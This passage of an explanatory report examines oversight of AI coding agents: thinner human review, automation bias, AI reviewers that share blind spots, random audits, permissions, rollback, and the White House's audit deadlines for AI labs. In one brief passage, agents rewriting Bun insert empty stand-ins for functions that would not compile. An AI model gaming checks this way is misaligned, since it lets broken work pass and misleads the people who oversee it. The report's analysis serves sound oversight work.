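Companies may have to pay for harm they did not cause. Without records, the firm would pay $200,000 on the 40 invalid claims, and even with good records it would pay $50,000. A small firm might drop a useful feature or stop using agents whose behavior it cannot reconstruct. This would leave patients worse off if people doing the same work by hand would make more mistakes.

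Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger, because courts have not had a chance to apply the new presumptions. The European Commission must publish its first evaluation of the directive by December 9, 2030.

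## Oversight when contribution and fault are uncertain

Compensation comes after the harm. To catch errors beforehand, most firms still rely on someone like Daniel to read the code. Sign-off rules assume that this person has read it properly, which agents have made harder to do.

### Less time for each change

Suppose a company's engineers submit 100 pull requests a week and reviewers spend 30 minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. If the engineers adopt agents and submit 24% more, in line with the rise estimated at Microsoft, reviewers with the same 50 hours can spend only about 24 minutes on each of the 124 pull requests. Spending 30 minutes on each would take another 12 hours a week.

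The rise can be much larger. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. Review changed as well:

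| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so these records don't prove that people read less. Developers' accounts suggest that many do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said they were more likely to review code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they were less likely to. Oversized pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Defects are harder to detect in large changes,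 according to research cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

Reviewers also get less help from authors. In the same survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain a change more often, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of rushed colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Fast merging could reflect efficient review or very little review, so a short queue does not show that reviewers are coping. In the two AI projects where monthly pull requests rose about twentyfold, Li and colleagues found that half still merged within about a day, although the slowest tenth took at least two weeks.

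### Acceptance, defects and later repairs

Project maintainers reject a large share of agents' work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests that agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46% rejection rate for bug fixes proposed by agents.

Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejections came from duplicate work, failed builds and tests, or reviewers abandoning the pull request. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labeled as AI-written merged as often as others, though they took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Employees may be better than outside contributors at choosing work the maintainers want.

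Evidence on defects is more limited. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. If those figures cover the same work, bugs per pull request fell by almost half. But the teams had chosen how much AI to use, and their pull requests also became much larger.

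He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Ruth's reminders would have passed both checks, because they failed after four weeks and the engineers repaired them instead of removing them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

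### Over-reliance on automated advice

People can also trust a machine too much when they have time to check it. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, those students missed it more often than students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

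Software reviewers may have a similar problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor faults than without the AI, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it flagged.

Developers recognize the risk. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of those asked said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The developers had found useful ways to handle most other problems with AI reviews, but not this one. Daniel could keep his judgment independent by writing down his concerns before opening the AI's comments, but he would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

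### A million lines and one engineer

Sometimes nobody could read all the code, however patient they were. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an early version of Fable 5 in May 2026 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error.

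The original had about 535,000 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, or more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner instead checked the process. He read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, and compared many parts of the new code with the old. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for faults. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When some agents used empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, he changed the agents' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

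He also relied on Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. He merged the code once every test had passed on all six types of computer system and he had confirmed that the tests had actually run.

Sumner could therefore vouch for the lines he had read, the test results and the way the agents had worked, but not for every line. That made him confident enough to merge the code but not yet to release it as a finished version, so Bun's users first received it as an optional test version.

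The translation introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now failed. In one, necessary work sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the code worked in development but failed on release. Sumner's team fixed all 19, and the new version also corrected 128 older bugs. Claude Code adopted the Rust version in June. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code.

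Bun suited this approach unusually well because the old program provided a correct answer for almost everything the new one had to do. Ruth's reminders had no earlier version to compare with, and the agent had written the tests itself.

### Tests and proofs

A test checks the product, so it works equally well whoever wrote the code. If Ruth's firm had required every feature to run on a year of data, the reminders would have failed before release, whether the fault lay in the agent's code or in Ruth's schedule.

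Agents often write the tests too, so the same wrong assumption can affect both the code and its tests. If an agent wrongly assumes that the log will stay small, it is likely to test the code on a small log. Firms sometimes require tests to run at least 90% of the lines, but a test can run a line without checking that its result is right. The reminder tests could have run every line on those twenty entries.

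A formal proof uses logic to show that code meets a precise requirement, such as "no patient receives the same reminder twice", and it can cover every possible input instead of a few examples. The reminder code could have met that requirement and still stalled the database, because the requirement sets no time limit. Someone must therefore decide what to prove and check that the proof's assumptions about the database and other software are true.

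### Review graded by possible harm

A firm can spend its review hours where a fault would do the most damage. Suppose 24 of the 124 weekly pull requests could stop the booking system or expose patients' records. If reviewers spent an hour on each of those, they would have about 16 minutes for each of the other 100 within the same 50 hours.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. One engineer, working with AI agents, built a digital signature service planned for a team of four. The engineer reviewed all the agents' code that handled business rules and customer-facing functions, and let an agent work alone on infrastructure and connections between systems. Written instructions listed actions the agents must not take. All code had to pass automated security checks and tests, and a person checked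 each feature before release.

The engineer finished in half the planned time, and checks before release found one defect. This was a single project, and its participants reported the results, so it doesn't show how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

The bank graded work by how much human judgment it needed, which can differ from how much harm it could do. Choosing how often a program runs is routine infrastructure work, but a bad choice helped stall Ruth's database. Her firm would do better to grade each change by the systems it could disrupt. Under that rule, a text-message feature that uses the shared booking database every five minutes would get an hour of review.

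Reviewers used to read a code change less closely if it came from a careful colleague. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works, because a reviewer can't tell how much of the code the colleague has examined. Basing the depth of review on the harm a change could do avoids this problem, because it doesn't require knowing who wrote what.

### Permissions, staged release and rollback

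Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do, even if nobody can predict its mistakes. If the agent has its own account that can read appointments but not delete them, it cannot erase the clinics' calendars, however badly it misinterprets its task.

In a staged release, a firm gives a new version to a few customers first and widens access if nothing goes wrong, so a fault reaches fewer people. But faults that depend on scale can go unnoticed in a small trial. If Ruth had first released the reminders to 5% of the clinics, the log would have grown by about 5,000 entries a day instead of 100,000 and taken about 600 days to reach the size that caused the outage.

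An alarm would have worked better. The firm could have set the system to turn off the reminders and alert an engineer once a round took one minute. If the time per round grew in proportion to the log and reached five minutes after a month, the alarm would have gone off after about six days.

Rollback, which means turning off a feature or restoring an earlier version, is often the fastest response to a failure because people can do it without first finding the cause. But it can't recall a text message or restore data that nobody backed up, and it becomes harder as more code depends on the change. Firms therefore need stronger checks before irreversible actions, and should practice rollback in advance.

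### Random audits

When reviewers can't examine every change closely, they can examine a random sample. Suppose a firm randomly selects 300 changes, experts spend an hour on each, and they find no faults. If a proportion *p* of all changes were faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

*(1 − p)^300*

If 1% of changes were faulty, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no faults. A firm that finds no faults in 300 sampled changes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 1%. More generally, when a sample of *n* changes contains no faults, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 changes with no faults.

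The audit doesn't require knowing whether Ruth or the agent wrote each line. The result does depend on several assumptions:

- **Random selection.** If engineers choose which changes to submit, they may leave out the ones they understand least.
- **Auditors who find the faults.** If auditors miss half of all faults, a clean sample limits the true rate to about 2%, not 1%. The firm can estimate how many they miss by planting known faults in test copies of the code.
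- **Stable conditions.** A clean sample from June says little about October if the firm has switched to a new model or given agents harder work since then.
- **Independent faults.** If one mistaken instruction affects hundreds of related changes, a sample drawn from only a few projects could miss all of them.

The limit on the fault rate also doesn't account for how serious the faults are. With a limit of 1%, a firm that makes 20,000 changes a year could have up to 200 faulty ones. That might be acceptable for misspelled labels but not for errors that delete medical records. Random audits work best as a check on low-risk changes, alongside a full review of all the most dangerous ones.

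### AI reviewers and shared errors

AI reviewers could read every change, and they are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best system, running on Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most serious comments. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

Opus 5 did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging (79.6%) than on bugs they had missed (64.2%). The systems' scores fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge from outside the change. Ruth's reminders had a fault of this kind, obvious only to someone who knew how fast the log would grow.

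Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than expected, because it may miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 28 of every 100 faults. Together they miss about eight if their misses are independent, but still miss 28 if both miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that shared misses are likely when one model family both writes and reviews the code, because the models had similar training. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

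In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A second review therefore adds more new findings when it comes from a different model, though some may be false alarms. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 samples of code, and none found anything in 19 of the samples. Combining the findings of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with those of a second model mostly added false alarms.

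Sumner's reviewers worked from separate conversations, which kept them from accepting the first copy's reasoning. But because they were the same model, they could still share its blind spots. The tests and the old version of Bun provided independent checks.

AI review may also leave people with as much to do as before. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, and in one comparison had slightly more. This may be because overloaded reviewers were the most likely to try it.

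### Decisions that need attribution

A firm can use any of these controls without dividing credit or fault, but it needs to estimate what caused its results if it plans to dismiss reviewers, give agents more freedom, or reward or punish particular people.

#### Cutting review staff

Suppose a manager sees a 24% rise in merged pull requests and proposes cutting review hours by a quarter. The rise doesn't show what would happen after the cut, because the firm measured it while reviewers were still working their full hours.

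The firm could test the proposal by cutting review hours for, say, 20 of 40 teams chosen at random and comparing them after six months with the 20 holdout teams, which keep the old arrangement. Serious outages would be too rare to show whether the cut had increased them. If each team has one every two years, a group of 20 would average five in six months. Even if the cut raised the rate by half, the average would rise only to 7.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Random audits of both groups' code would provide many more observations.

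A staggered rollout is easier to arrange when everyone wants the new tool. The firm introduces it to a few teams at a time, in random order, and compares the teams that have it with those still waiting. A study by He and colleagues used a similar comparison, but the developers chose when to start using AI. Output per developer at the company studied rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Some of that rise occurred among all developers at once, and the main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

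The difference matters for staffing. If AI had roughly doubled output, about 48 of every 100 engineers could produce the old number of pull requests. If it raised output to 1.46 times the old level, it would take about 68. Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because other statistical methods gave smaller effects. A staggered rollout loses its comparison group once the last team has the tool, so the firm should leave enough time between stages for slow faults to appear.

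The firm must also count costs that arise after the code is written:

*net gain = writing time saved − extra review − extra repairs − cost of the agents*

Suppose agents save a team 120 hours of writing a month. Extra review takes 35 hours, repairs take 25, and the agents cost as much as 20 hours of work, which leaves a gain of 40 hours. If the team cuts the extra review to five hours, the gain at first appears to be 70. But if repairs later rise to 75 hours a month, the gain falls to 20. A trial that ended before repairs rose would make the reduced review look like the better policy.

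#### Widening an agent's permissions

A good record under supervision can make an agent look safer than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, agents made 50 faulty ones and reviewers caught 40, so ten reached users, a rate of 1%. If the firm let the agents release code without review because of that record, the rate would rise to 5%.

The firm needs to know how often the agents' work is faulty before reviewers correct it, so it should record the faults reviewers catch as well as those they miss. On live systems, it can have the agent propose each action and a person decide whether to carry it out. If experts would have rejected only one proposal in 1,000, and that one was harmless, the firm has some reason to let the agent act alone on similar tasks, but much less reason to let it do so on new ones.

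#### Judging individuals

Individual records usually contain too few failures to compare people fairly. Suppose every engineer at a firm approves 50 changes a year, and each change has a 2% chance of causing a fault. Engineers would average one fault a year, but about 36% would have none and about 8% would have three or more. Among 25 equally careful engineers, about two would look unusually careless by chance.

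Skilled reviewers may also look worse because they get the hardest changes. Randomly assigning similar changes to reviewers would make the comparison fairer, but doing this for every change would waste expertise. It is usually better to judge what a person did with the time and information they had, which doesn't require estimating how much of an outage they caused.

### What outsiders need to see

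An auditor who sees only a firm's written rules will learn that someone must approve every change, but not that Daniel had 40 changes to approve that day. The auditor needs the full list of changes and incidents, records of when people opened and approved each change, and the right to choose the sample. If the firm chooses it, the auditor can no longer use a clean sample of 300 to put an upper limit on the fault rate. The auditor should also be able to question staff privately and watch the firm roll back a change.

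After a serious failure, an investigator needs more detail about a single event, including the exact model and instructions, the agent's commands and permissions, and any earlier warnings. The firm must protect these records from changes and preferably keep a copy of the system so the investigator can repeat the run. Without that copy, the investigator may have to rely on the agent's own explanation.

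Stanford Law School argues that, besides access to evidence, accountability requires authority to intervene, a workable way to contest a decision, and an institution able to correct the process behind it. For instance, a clinic should be able to report duplicate messages to someone who can stop them, and the firm should have to respond to an auditor's findings.

Outsiders' findings also need to reach the public in a useful form. METR saw much of Anthropic's evidence on whether AI had pushed research past the company's threshold, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. An auditor could partly solve this problem by publishing its conclusion, the kinds of evidence it examined and any access the company refused, while leaving out technical secrets.

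#### The White House deadlines

Outside audits of the largest AI companies may soon become more common. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines, which apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

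| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

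The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to help identify gaps, but may at first have no agreed standard for judging the company. Each company will hire its own auditor, so the audits' value will depend partly on whether an auditor can report bad news without losing the contract.

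### Whether heavy control wastes the gains

Some companies want people to stop reviewing code altogether. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Supporters see human review as the bottleneck that keeps firms from benefiting from faster coding. Other organizations, including the Linux project Debian, require human review of every change.

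Some evidence supports less review. At the company studied by He and colleagues, review became thinner without a visible rise in reversed changes. AI reviewers improved greatly in five months. Control can also prevent useful work. Sumner estimated that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and said his team would never have done it. Requiring someone to read all million lines would probably have left users with the old version's memory bugs.

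These are good reasons to stop reviewing every change equally, but not to stop reviewing dangerous ones. Suppose an hour of review costs $100. If reviewing a change to a help page prevents an average of $20 in losses, the firm wastes $80 by requiring it. If Daniel had spent an hour reviewing Ruth's reminders, he would have saved the clinics an average of $16,000.

Many controls also take little extra work for each additional change. Once the firm has built a test with a realistic log, or an alarm for slow rounds, it can apply that control to thousands of changes. Sumner's million lines passed through controls of this kind, and he still withheld the finished release until he had more evidence.

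Firms that stop human review may find it hard to restart. Engineers learn how a system works partly by reviewing its code, and one developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues was reluctant to fully automate review for that reason. If an outage later requires an engineer who understands the firm's booking database, the firm can't train one quickly. Rather than stop all review, a firm could drop routine review for a random half of its low-risk changes, audit a sample from both halves, and extend the policy only if the faults it lets through cost less than the reviewer time it saves.
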